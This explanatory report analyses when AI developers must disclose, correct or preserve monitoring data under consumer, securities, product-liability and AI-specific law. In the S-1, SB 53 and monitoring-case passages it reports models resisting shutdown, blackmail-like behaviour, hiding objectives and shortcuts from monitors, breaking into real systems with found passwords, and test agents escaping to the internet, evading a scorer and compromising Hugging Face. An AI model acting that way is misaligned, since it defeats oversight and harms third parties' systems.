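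California's motor-vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In 2024 the company agreed to pay $112,500 to the state's utilities commission, $1.5 million to the federal regulator, and a $500,000 criminal fine. The fine was part of a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold back a criminal charge as long as the company meets certain conditions. Cruise admitted in the agreement that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Losing the permits harmed Cruise's business far more than the three payments, which came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company of its size. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

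The Cruise case was easy to prove for reasons that mostly don't apply to chatbots. It involved one crash with one recording, and Cruise had to give a particular agency a written account of it by a fixed date. Anyone could compare the account with the recording and see what was missing, without estimating how common a problem was or arguing about a classifier's false alarms. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI, by contrast, are comparing advertisements, blog posts and test scores with internal records they mostly haven't seen.

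### Which gaps are proved

The table sorts the cases by the four kinds of contradiction set out earlier. Some cases involve more than one kind, and each of these appears under the kind that the evidence best supports.

| Case | Kind of contradiction | Admitted or documented | Still only alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | Safeguard weaker than stated | Safeguards can degrade in long conversations | OpenAI knew this while Adam was using ChatGPT |
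| Tumbler Ridge | Procedure not followed | OpenAI flagged and closed the account and didn't call the police | Executives overruled the investigators |
| Doe | Procedure not followed | OpenAI closed the account, upheld the closure, then reversed it | Nobody acted on Doe's report |
| Florida and eight other states | Known risk left out | OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and useful | It knew that the advertising was misleading |
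| October 2025 estimates | Behaviour commoner than stated | About 0.15% and 0.07% of weekly users | No earlier figure to contradict |
| GPT-4o update | Safeguard weaker than stated | Tests failed to catch the flattery | That OpenAI understood the danger when it launched GPT-4o in 2024 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Safeguard weaker than stated | Monitors mostly missed the poor work | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Safeguard weaker than stated | Written reasoning concealed more of the shortcuts | None |
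| Cruise | Known risk left out | Cruise admitted filing a false report | None |

Cruise is the only company here that has admitted making a false statement while it had the true facts. OpenAI and Google have admitted that a safeguard or a test worked less well than people might have supposed, but they chose how to disclose this and usually did not concede that their earlier statements were untrue.

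The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are probably the closest to proving that OpenAI's records and public statements diverged, because OpenAI accepts that the main events happened. They still have to find a public statement in force in June 2025 that the company's conduct contradicted. The Raine family has many public statements to cite but no dated document that shows what OpenAI knew.

No plaintiff has yet produced an internal prevalence figure that contradicts a public one. The clearest example of a behaviour proving more common than stated is still GPT-5.4's harassment rate, for which OpenAI published both the estimate and the measurement.

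## When the law requires a developer to speak, correct or look

American law has no general rule requiring a company to publish what its monitoring finds. But a developer whose records contradict its public statements may have deceived customers, misled investors, failed to warn users or broken a reporting statute. How the company's knowledge affects its liability depends on the claim. An honest mistake is no defence to some of these claims, while for others a company that never examined its data is in a stronger position than one that did.

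### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has used the same definition of deception since 1983. A company deceives consumers if its claim or omission is likely to mislead people who are behaving reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or how they use it. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was actually misled. Courts discount vague praise as sales talk.

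The FTC also expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it. How much evidence it needs depends on the claim, the harm if the claim is false, and the cost of testing it. A company that says "tests show" must have the tests. A safety claim can therefore be deceptive even if it later turns out to be true, if the company lacked evidence when it made the claim. In 2025 the FTC applied this rule to Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that it was 53% accurate on general text. The rule is the closest consumer law comes to a duty to monitor, but it applies only to companies that make a claim.

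The most useful example for AI error rates is Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts clinical summaries in patients' electronic records. At least four major Texas hospitals used the software, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate" that were both below 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024).

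A rate that low is very hard to support. By the earlier rule for a count of zero, Pieces would have needed to find no severe errors in about 300,000 summaries, using a method that never missed one. Even a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would have meant about 54 severe errors in the 5.4 million summaries that Pieces said its software had produced.

The Texas attorney general called Pieces' figures "likely inaccurate" and alleged that they may have violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The two sides settled through an assurance of voluntary compliance, a set of promises that they filed in a district court in late August 2024 (Holland & Knight, 2024). According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces must clearly explain what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. It must also tell customers about harmful uses of its products that are "known or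 reasonably knowable", which covers uses the company should have known about as well as those it did. Pieces paid nothing, and it told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its rate accurately.

No court examined the rates, so the case doesn't establish that they were wrong. But Pieces said the settlement focused only on the hallucination rate, so a state can apparently act on a number alone, even if no patient was injured. A developer that publishes a prevalence figure should expect the same questions about what it counted and how.

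A company's knowledge matters more when a state or a customer seeks money. Texas can seek up to $10,000 per violation, and a Texas consumer can recover up to three times the economic loss if the company acted knowingly. Florida's civil penalties require a wilful violation, but the statute counts a violation as wilful if the company should have known its conduct was deceptive. Internal data that no executive read could therefore support a penalty in Florida's suit against OpenAI. Silence is harder to punish, because the Texas provision on withheld information applies only if the company knew the information and held it back to induce a sale.

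State attorneys general can sue under these laws, and so can consumers in most states, although only the government can enforce the FTC Act. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order, and each later violation can cost the company more than $50,000.

### Securities law

Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, bans false statements to investors about material facts. It also bans leaving out facts when the omission makes the company's other statements misleading. The rule covers private share sales as well as public ones, so a developer can violate it years before going public.

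The rule does not ban silence, as the Supreme Court unanimously confirmed in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored a high-sulphur fuel oil, and a new international shipping rule was about to eliminate much of the demand for it. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its filings, and its shares fell by about 41% when it announced that storage contracts had dropped. The Court held that the company's silence could not support a claim under this part of Rule 10b-5 unless it made some other statement misleading, even if another regulation required disclosure. It gave the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake, who tells a half-truth if he tells his parents he had dessert but not if he says nothing.

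This rule therefore doesn't require a developer that has never discussed harassment by its model to disclose a rising harassment rate. But if the developer tells investors that its new filter has cut harassment, while its telemetry shows a fall in English and a sharp rise in every other language, the statement may be a half-truth even if it is accurate on average.

Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 must also show that the company intended to deceive them or was reckless, and they need specific facts to support this before they can obtain internal documents. This is difficult when knowledge is divided among employees, and courts disagree about whether they can combine what each one knew. The SEC can also sue, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

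The rules are stricter when a company sells shares in a public offering. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets buyers sue if the registration statement contains false claims or omits facts that the SEC's rules required. Buyers don't have to prove intent, and the company has few defences. Their damages can't exceed what they lost relative to the offering price. Opinions can also be misleading. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court reasoned that investors expect a company to have made some inquiry before stating a belief. A developer that writes "we believe our safeguards are effective" in an offering document may therefore be implying that it checked whether they work.

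A company can also mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. Facebook's annual report for 2016 warned that improper access to users' data could harm its business. By then it had known for more than a year that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained such data. In 2023 a federal appeals court in California let investors sue over the warning, even though Facebook didn't yet know that the misuse would damage its business. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in November 2024, then dismissed it without a ruling, so the decision stands in California and the other western states the court covers. The SEC had brought a similar case in 2019, which Facebook settled for $100 million without admitting or denying the charges.

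Anthropic's offering documents, filed in October 2026, a month before it went public, contain both kinds of sentence. Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*), and some describe events that had already occurred. Anthropic disclosed that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals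 beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

Other sentences in the S-1 are conditional. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that misaligned behaviour by models working inside the company "could undermine" its research. Anthropic reported that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

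Under the Facebook decision, investors have little basis to sue over the disclosures about past events. They could more easily challenge the word "may" in the last sentence. If a dated internal evaluation showed that the measurements had already deteriorated by October, an investor could argue that Anthropic had presented an existing problem as a mere risk. Anthropic would presumably reply that investors already knew, because it discusses the difficulty of testing its models at length in its system cards.

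Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues more broadly that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as ordinary business problems and plays down the danger. That may be fair, but a calm tone is not a false statement of fact. An investor claiming to have been misled would need evidence that the company's own assessments were much more alarming. Securities law also protects only investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic says little in the filing about risks to everyone else. That is roughly what one should expect, because the filing's legal purpose is to inform people buying shares.

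Many courts expect a company to correct a statement that was false when made, but they disagree about whether it must update one that was reasonable when made but that later data contradict. OpenAI's estimate of GPT-5.4's harassment rate was an imperfect forecast that came with a warning, so the higher figure measured after release probably created no duty to correct it. That reasoning would not cover repeating the old figure in a new sales document, which would be a new statement.

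### Product liability and the duty to warn

Someone injured by a product can sue without identifying any false statement. In California, a manufacturer is liable for failing to warn of risks that were known, or knowable from the accepted science of the time. Many states also recognise a duty to warn after the sale. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of American law influence many judges, sets out four conditions for it:

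- The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
- The seller can identify the people at risk and can assume that they don't know about it.
- A warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is serious enough to justify the trouble of warning them.

For most products, the middle two conditions are the difficult ones to meet, because the maker of a ladder, for example, seldom knows who owns it ten years later. But a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers has an account for most regular users and can show them a warning the same day. Any dispute is therefore likely to be about when the company knew or should have known of the risk, and how serious the risk was.

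The Raine family could use this rule without having to identify a false advertisement. If OpenAI knew by early 2025 that its safeguards weakened in long conversations, it could have warned the people having them. The family would still need to show that a warning would have changed what happened. That is hard to prove about a 16-year-old in crisis, although a warning to his parents might have had a better chance of making a difference.

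Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide, insofar as they concerned the design of its chatbot app rather than the ideas expressed in it. A European Union directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply it.

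Internal knowledge matters most for punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. California allows them on clear and convincing evidence of malice, which includes a wilful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. Constructive knowledge isn't enough, because a defendant must be aware of a risk to consciously disregard it. A company pays punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the misconduct, authorised it, ratified it or knowingly employed an unfit person. This may explain why the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that Altman himself ratified the decision not to call the police.

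Ford's experience with the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank tended to rupture in rear-end collisions, shows that a company's own test data can count against it with a jury. Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness, and the company sold the car without the inexpensive changes that would have reduced it. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the award to $3.5 million, which a California appeals court upheld in 1981.

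### What the new AI statutes cover

SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. All covered developers are barred from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Those above the revenue threshold also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their own published safety frameworks.

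The ban doesn't apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believed a reassuring figure but had ignored an internal report contradicting it might meet the first condition and fail the second. Legislators added this exception late. A California Assembly analysis of the bill lists it with other concessions, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

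The phrase "catastrophic risk" limits the ban far more than the exception does. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular conduct, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. Adam Raine's death, the stalking of Jane Doe and even the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which killed eight people, all fall well outside this definition. A developer could lie about how its model responds to suicidal teenagers without violating the Act, though consumer law would still apply.

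Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Mayer Brown's (2025) list of these incidents includes harm from a catastrophic risk and death or injury from loss of control of a model. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

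Two incidents show how narrow these categories are. Anthropic's four models broke into real systems, but they killed and injured no one and, on the company's account, deceived no one, so the break-ins probably fall outside the law. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a much larger event in July 2026, when some 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal test of hacking ability found a way to communicate, reached the open internet and tried to evade the automated scorer. About 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but nobody died. Whether OpenAI had to report the incident under SB 53 would depend on whether evading a scorer counts as deceiving the developer, and whether a hacking test counts as one designed to elicit the behaviour.

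SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Developers must publish their assessments of released models, but they can do this in an ordinary system card, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and only against large developers.

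A developer that finds a serious risk has to tell the truth about it, but SB 53 doesn't require the developer to reduce it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for this omission and for providing no way to verify that companies keep their commitments. The criticism is right that the law imposes no general duty to reduce risk, but a large developer can be fined for not carrying out a mitigation its framework promises. Perez finds the same pattern elsewhere. Only seven of the 40 AI governance instruments he examined in the United States, Europe and Asia contain binding requirements about stopping a system.

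New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in March 2026 brought it closer to the Californian law, including in its revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The act also bans false or misleading statements. The main difference is that developers must report incidents faster, within 72 hours. The governor's office says this period starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred, so a company could still investigate slowly. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules, so New York could tighten its requirements without a new statute. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Injured people cannot sue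 under the act, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* points out.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who can query a developer's telemetry could find a contradiction that no outsider would otherwise see, but one who reads only policies and minutes will mostly learn whether those documents exist.

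Legislators have started to pass separate laws on the harms that these laws leave out. California's SB 243, on companion chatbots, requires operators to publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal users. From July 2027, operators must also count how many times they refer users to crisis services and report the number each year. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. But the law covers only chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, and companies will probably argue about which of their products do.

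The EU's AI Act is broader. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and to track, document and report serious incidents. A single death, or serious harm to one person's health, can be a serious incident if the AI system led to it directly or indirectly. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to demonstrate compliance, gives them ten days to report a death after learning that their model was involved. A developer could therefore have to report a case like Adam Raine's if it happened in Europe, but would not have to in California.

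The code also commits its signatories to monitoring their models after release to assess systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta has refused. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, even for a negligent violation. It can also fine a company for giving the Commission misleading information. The AI Act has no general ban on misleading the public about a model's safety, which the EU leaves to its consumer law. The Act also gives injured users no right to compensation.

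### Whether there is a duty to look

Most of these American rules take effect only after a developer has spoken or discovered something. SB 53's 15-day period, for example, begins when someone discovers the incident. A developer that said and measured little would have few legal duties, at least until someone was hurt. Legal writers have tried to close this gap in two ways, one based on the company's relationship with its users and the other on what a careful company is legally presumed to know.

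*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) starts from the relationship between developer and user. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must act in another person's interests because that person depends on their judgement. Lange argues that developers control features of an assistant that affect users' mental health and decisions, and that users can't inspect the design choices behind them and come to rely on the assistant over months of use. Lange also argues that the developer has undertaken to act for the user by designing an assistant that appears attentive and concerned and invites people to confide in it. For Lange, this undertaking distinguishes developers from employers, who have control over their staff but aren't fiduciaries on that basis alone.

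On this view, developers owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and care includes monitoring for harm across all users. A developer could breach the duty even if no one was hurt, and disclaiming the duty in small print might not protect it. The developer of a companion app would have to do more than the developer of a productivity tool, but Lange thinks the duty applies even to a general-purpose assistant if someone uses it for months and entrusts it with personal information.

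This is a philosophical and legal argument, and courts have not adopted it as a general rule for AI developers. Its weakest step is the claim that the company has undertaken to put the customer's interests before its own. A friendly tone is thin evidence of such a promise, since many businesses have friendly staff without making one. In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to similar proposals for social media companies because directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, who may profit from practices that harm users. A duty to watch for harm can also conflict with the confidentiality that leads people to trust a fiduciary.

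Company directors have an established duty to monitor, but they owe it to the company and its shareholders. Under Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's main company, directors can be liable if they made no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system for the company's central risks, or if they knowingly ignored its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak, because its board allegedly had no system for overseeing food safety. Model safety is as central to an AI developer as food safety was to Blue Bell. But the duty is easy to satisfy, because the shareholder must prove bad faith. A board that receives a mediocre safety report every quarter has probably done enough.

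The argument from constructive knowledge has firmer legal support. Courts often apply the idea to manufacturers, and they have traditionally required makers of prescription drugs to keep testing and monitoring after sale. Applied to AI, the argument is that developers know some users are in crisis, since OpenAI has published estimates of how many, and that they have tools to measure how models respond to those users. If a careful developer would use those tools, a court should treat one that doesn't as knowing what it would have found. Calculator hacking fits this reasoning well because an audit could have caught it before release.

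A developer might try to avoid liability by designing its system so that harm can't be seen. It could delete conversations immediately, exclude some products from analysis or run the model on customers' own computers, and say it did so for privacy. If courts accepted that explanation without question, the company that monitored least would have the best defence. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts examine an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of how careful its developer was. Under that approach, a court could fault a developer for deciding not to install a monitor. Where a law requires actual knowledge, prosecutors and plaintiffs can sometimes rely on wilful blindness instead, but they must show that the company believed wrongdoing was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

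Privacy can also be a developer's real reason for not keeping conversations. Deleted conversations can't leak, and a hospital may refuse to buy a model whose developer keeps its patients' conversations. European law also requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. A court that treated every such choice as concealment would push developers to watch people more closely than most users would like.

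Privacy is a much stronger reason not to identify individual users than not to measure rates. Anthropic and OpenAI measure rates without showing analysts who the users are, so a developer that already processes conversations on its servers would have trouble explaining why it couldn't. An open-weight developer (one that lets others download and run its model) has a better excuse, since it never receives most conversations. Both kinds of developer could still test their models in simulated use.

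Constructive knowledge doesn't help a plaintiff much with failures that nobody had imagined. The plaintiff must also show that monitoring would have prevented the injury, and a prevalence figure doesn't identify which user is about to be hurt. Even when the argument succeeds, it normally establishes negligence, not fraud or the conscious disregard needed for punitive damages.

| Source of the duty | When it applies | Knowledge required | Who enforces it | Consequence |
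|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer law | A material claim or omission is likely to mislead | None for basic liability; some penalties require it | FTC, state attorneys general, consumers in most states | Court orders, refunds, damages; fines of up to $10,000 per violation in Texas |
| Rule 10b-5 | The company tells investors something false or half-true | Intent or recklessness | SEC, investors, prosecutors | Damages, fines, prison |
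| Section 11 | An offering document contains false statements or omits required facts | None on the company's part | Buyers of the shares | Damages limited by the offering price |
| Duty to warn | Users face a substantial risk they don't know about | Actual or constructive; conscious disregard for punitive damages | Injured people and their families | Compensation, sometimes punitive damages |
| California SB 53 | A false statement about catastrophic risk, or a critical safety incident | Good faith and reasonableness excuse a statement; the reporting period starts on discovery | California attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
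| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53, from January 2027 | The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident occurred | New York attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Every year from 2028 | None for the audit | Independent auditors check the developer | Depends on what the audit finds |
| EU AI Act | Continuously for systemic risks, and after a serious incident | Negligence is enough for a fine | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
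| Delaware directors' duty | The board has no system for monitoring central risks, or ignores its warnings | Bad faith | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | Damages paid to the company |

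## What records are kept and what is deleted

Nobody can use deleted monitoring data to show that a company's public statement was wrong. Developers delete much of this data on a schedule, and American law mostly allows this until they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. They must then keep any relevant data, and the penalty for losing it depends heavily on why it was lost.

A single flagged conversation can leave traces in five kinds of record. The log holds one user's raw conversation, and a classifier score shows what the software detected in it. A dashboard combines many scores into a rate, which analysts interpret in a research report. Staff messages show who discussed the issue. Reports and messages are usually the best evidence of actual knowledge, because employees wrote them. In October 2025, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to hand over emails and Slack messages, including some about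 its deletion of material from a library of pirated books, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025).

### Current retention policies

The leading developers' published policies give retention periods for users' data, but not for dashboards, research reports or staff messages. The table draws on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and its terms for API customers, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

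| Record | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini app) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved consumer chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | 18 months unless the user changes the setting |
| Temporary chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days for business users, unless flagged | 72 hours |
| API traffic | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Separate terms |
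| Flagged chat | Longer if security or the law requires | Up to 2 years | Longer if security or the law requires |
| Classifier score | Up to 30 days in API logs | Up to 7 years if flagged | No stated period |
| Chat read by a human reviewer | No stated period | No stated period | Up to 3 years, even if the user deletes it |

Most of these periods are maximums, so they don't guarantee that a record will still exist when somebody needs it. All three companies also reserve the right to keep data longer for legal reasons.

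Anthropic can delete a flagged conversation after two years and keep its score for another five, during which nobody can read the conversation to check whether the flag was right. In the earlier example, only about 15% of flags were correct. A plaintiff could use an old score against Anthropic, and the company would no longer have the text to rebut it. OpenAI's API logs keep the text and scores for the same 30 days, so no score outlasts its text, but both are then lost.

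A developer can keep the rates it calculated from conversations after deleting the conversations themselves. Anthropic may keep de-identified data longer for research or statistics, and OpenAI's promise to delete a chat doesn't cover a copy already separated from the user's account.

The rules for business customers changed twice in 2026. Some of these customers had zero data retention, under which the developer keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. In June Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one works.

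Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that privacy rules had prevented banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models. But Anthropic has not fully dropped the requirement. In November 2026, its *Covered Models* still gave 30 days' retention as the default, with zero retention available to eligible customers for a limited time.

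Anthropic and OpenAI are both now moving monitoring data to their customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that can store this data in the customer's cloud account and send flags to the customer's staff. OpenAI had previewed its own version two weeks earlier, when Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's data-logging requirement. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company receives a limited signal about the type of risk, and its staff can't read the conversation even after a flag.

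These systems protect confidential records, but they change who holds the evidence. A company has to preserve only what it possesses or controls. Someone harmed by an AI system at a bank might have to get the conversation from the bank, while the developer could truthfully say it had seen only a category and a severity rating.

### When deletion is lawful

American law doesn't generally require companies to keep everything. In *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), which arose from the shredding of documents about the energy company Enron, the Supreme Court accepted that companies commonly adopt retention policies partly to keep information from others, including the government. A manager who tells staff to follow a valid policy does nothing wrong in ordinary circumstances.

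The duty to preserve records can begin well before anyone files a lawsuit. A lawyer's letter usually triggers it, and a report that a user has died may too. The company must then issue a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting anything relevant, and suspend any automatic deletion that would erase relevant records. Under the official commentary reproduced in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)*, judges should consider how clearly the company was on notice and avoid hindsight.

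Courts look for a specific dispute before requiring a developer to keep records, because a service with a billion users can always expect somebody to sue and could otherwise never delete anything. The Raine family's suit in August 2025 put OpenAI on notice of one kind of claim, and similar suits followed. A later plaintiff could argue that OpenAI should by then have been keeping flagged conversations about suicide, even from users whose names it had no reason to know. Each new case strengthens that argument, although a court might still find it too broad.

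Deleting records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years. It can be a crime even if the investigation hasn't started.

### Rule 37(e), question by question

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic records in federal lawsuits. Its current version took effect in December 2015. Judges apply its requirements in a fixed order, and a company can avoid sanctions at several points.

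The judge first asks whether the company had a duty to preserve the record for this lawsuit. If the record disappeared before that duty arose, the rule provides no sanction. Breaking another record-keeping requirement, such as a duty to keep a file for a regulator, doesn't necessarily mean the developer wronged the plaintiff, since that requirement may exist for unrelated reasons.

If the company had a duty to preserve the data, the judge considers whether it took reasonable steps to do so. A company that issued a proper hold and then lost data in a flood faces no sanction, because the rule doesn't require perfection. Routine deletion in good faith counts in the company's favour, but the prospect of a lawsuit may require the company to suspend it. The judge also weighs the cost of preservation and the company's resources and experience, so a large AI developer will find it harder than most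 defendants to justify a loss.

A company that failed to take reasonable steps to preserve information can still avoid sanctions if the information can be restored or replaced from other sources. The judge may order a search of backups and decide who pays for it. If the search recovers the information, the rule allows no further measures.

If the lost information can't be recovered, the judge considers whether the loss caused prejudice, meaning harm to the other side's case. The judge can't impose sanctions unless there was prejudice or bad intent. If there was prejudice, the judge can order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure it, such as barring the company from using certain evidence or letting both sides tell the jury about the loss. These measures can't include barring all of the company's evidence on its central defence.

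The harshest sanctions require a finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of the information. Allman (2024) calls this standard "specific intent", and even gross negligence doesn't meet it. After such a finding, the judge may presume that the lost records were unfavourable to the company, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or end the case by dismissing the company's claim or entering judgment against it. The other side doesn't have to prove prejudice separately.

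Before 2015, several federal appeals courts allowed the presumption that lost records were damaging even when a company had lost them through negligence, according to the *Judicature* article *Rule 37(e)*. The rule-makers reasoned that a careless company is as likely to lose helpful records as damaging ones. That is logical, but the resulting rule makes intent, which is hard to prove, the most valuable thing a plaintiff can establish.

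Whether lost monitoring data can be replaced can depend on the kind of record. If conversations have been deleted, a surviving dashboard may still show how often the classifier flagged something. It can't show how often the behaviour really happened, because nobody can check the flags by hand any more, or what the model told a particular user.

The Raine case is in California state court, where Rule 37(e) doesn't apply. California has its own rule protecting parties that lose records through the routine, good-faith operation of a computer system. A California appeals court held in 2023 that this protection ends once a lawsuit is probable or likely to arise, so the duty to preserve records starts at about the same point as under the federal rule.

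### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

The largest dispute over deleted AI records so far is about copyright. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training its models on Times articles. The newspaper wanted ChatGPT's conversations to find out how often the chatbot reproduced its articles. OpenAI told the court in January 2025 that it had no existing way to preserve only the conversations that mentioned the publishers' work.

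On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to stop deleting ChatGPT's output logs and to store separately any it would normally have deleted. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that the order covered chats users had deleted and data that privacy laws might entitle them to have erased. Wang declined to reconsider a few days later because she thought it was too early to judge whether the burden was proportionate.

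OpenAI called the order an "overreach" that put users' privacy at risk, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* quotes several angry users who had just learned that their deleted chats still existed. Their objection is serious because people had confided in ChatGPT after OpenAI told them they could delete what they wrote, and nearly all of them had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

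District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

The same reasoning applies to safety data. Suppose 1% of a million conversations involve planning a crime, and users delete half of those but only a tenth of the rest. Of the 896,000 remaining conversations, 5,000 involve planning a crime, or about 0.56%. An analyst who had only the remaining conversations would report little more than half the true rate.

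The parties negotiated an end to the order. MLex's *OpenAI, news outlets' plan to sample chat data approved by US judge* (2025) reported that the judge approved a plan in August to sample the preserved chats. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, released OpenAI from preserving new data as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had named. OpenAI's ordinary duties under Rule 37(e) continued.

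Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for one user, region or product. This is sensible, because such a system would have let OpenAI offer the judge a much narrower option than keeping everyone's deleted chats.

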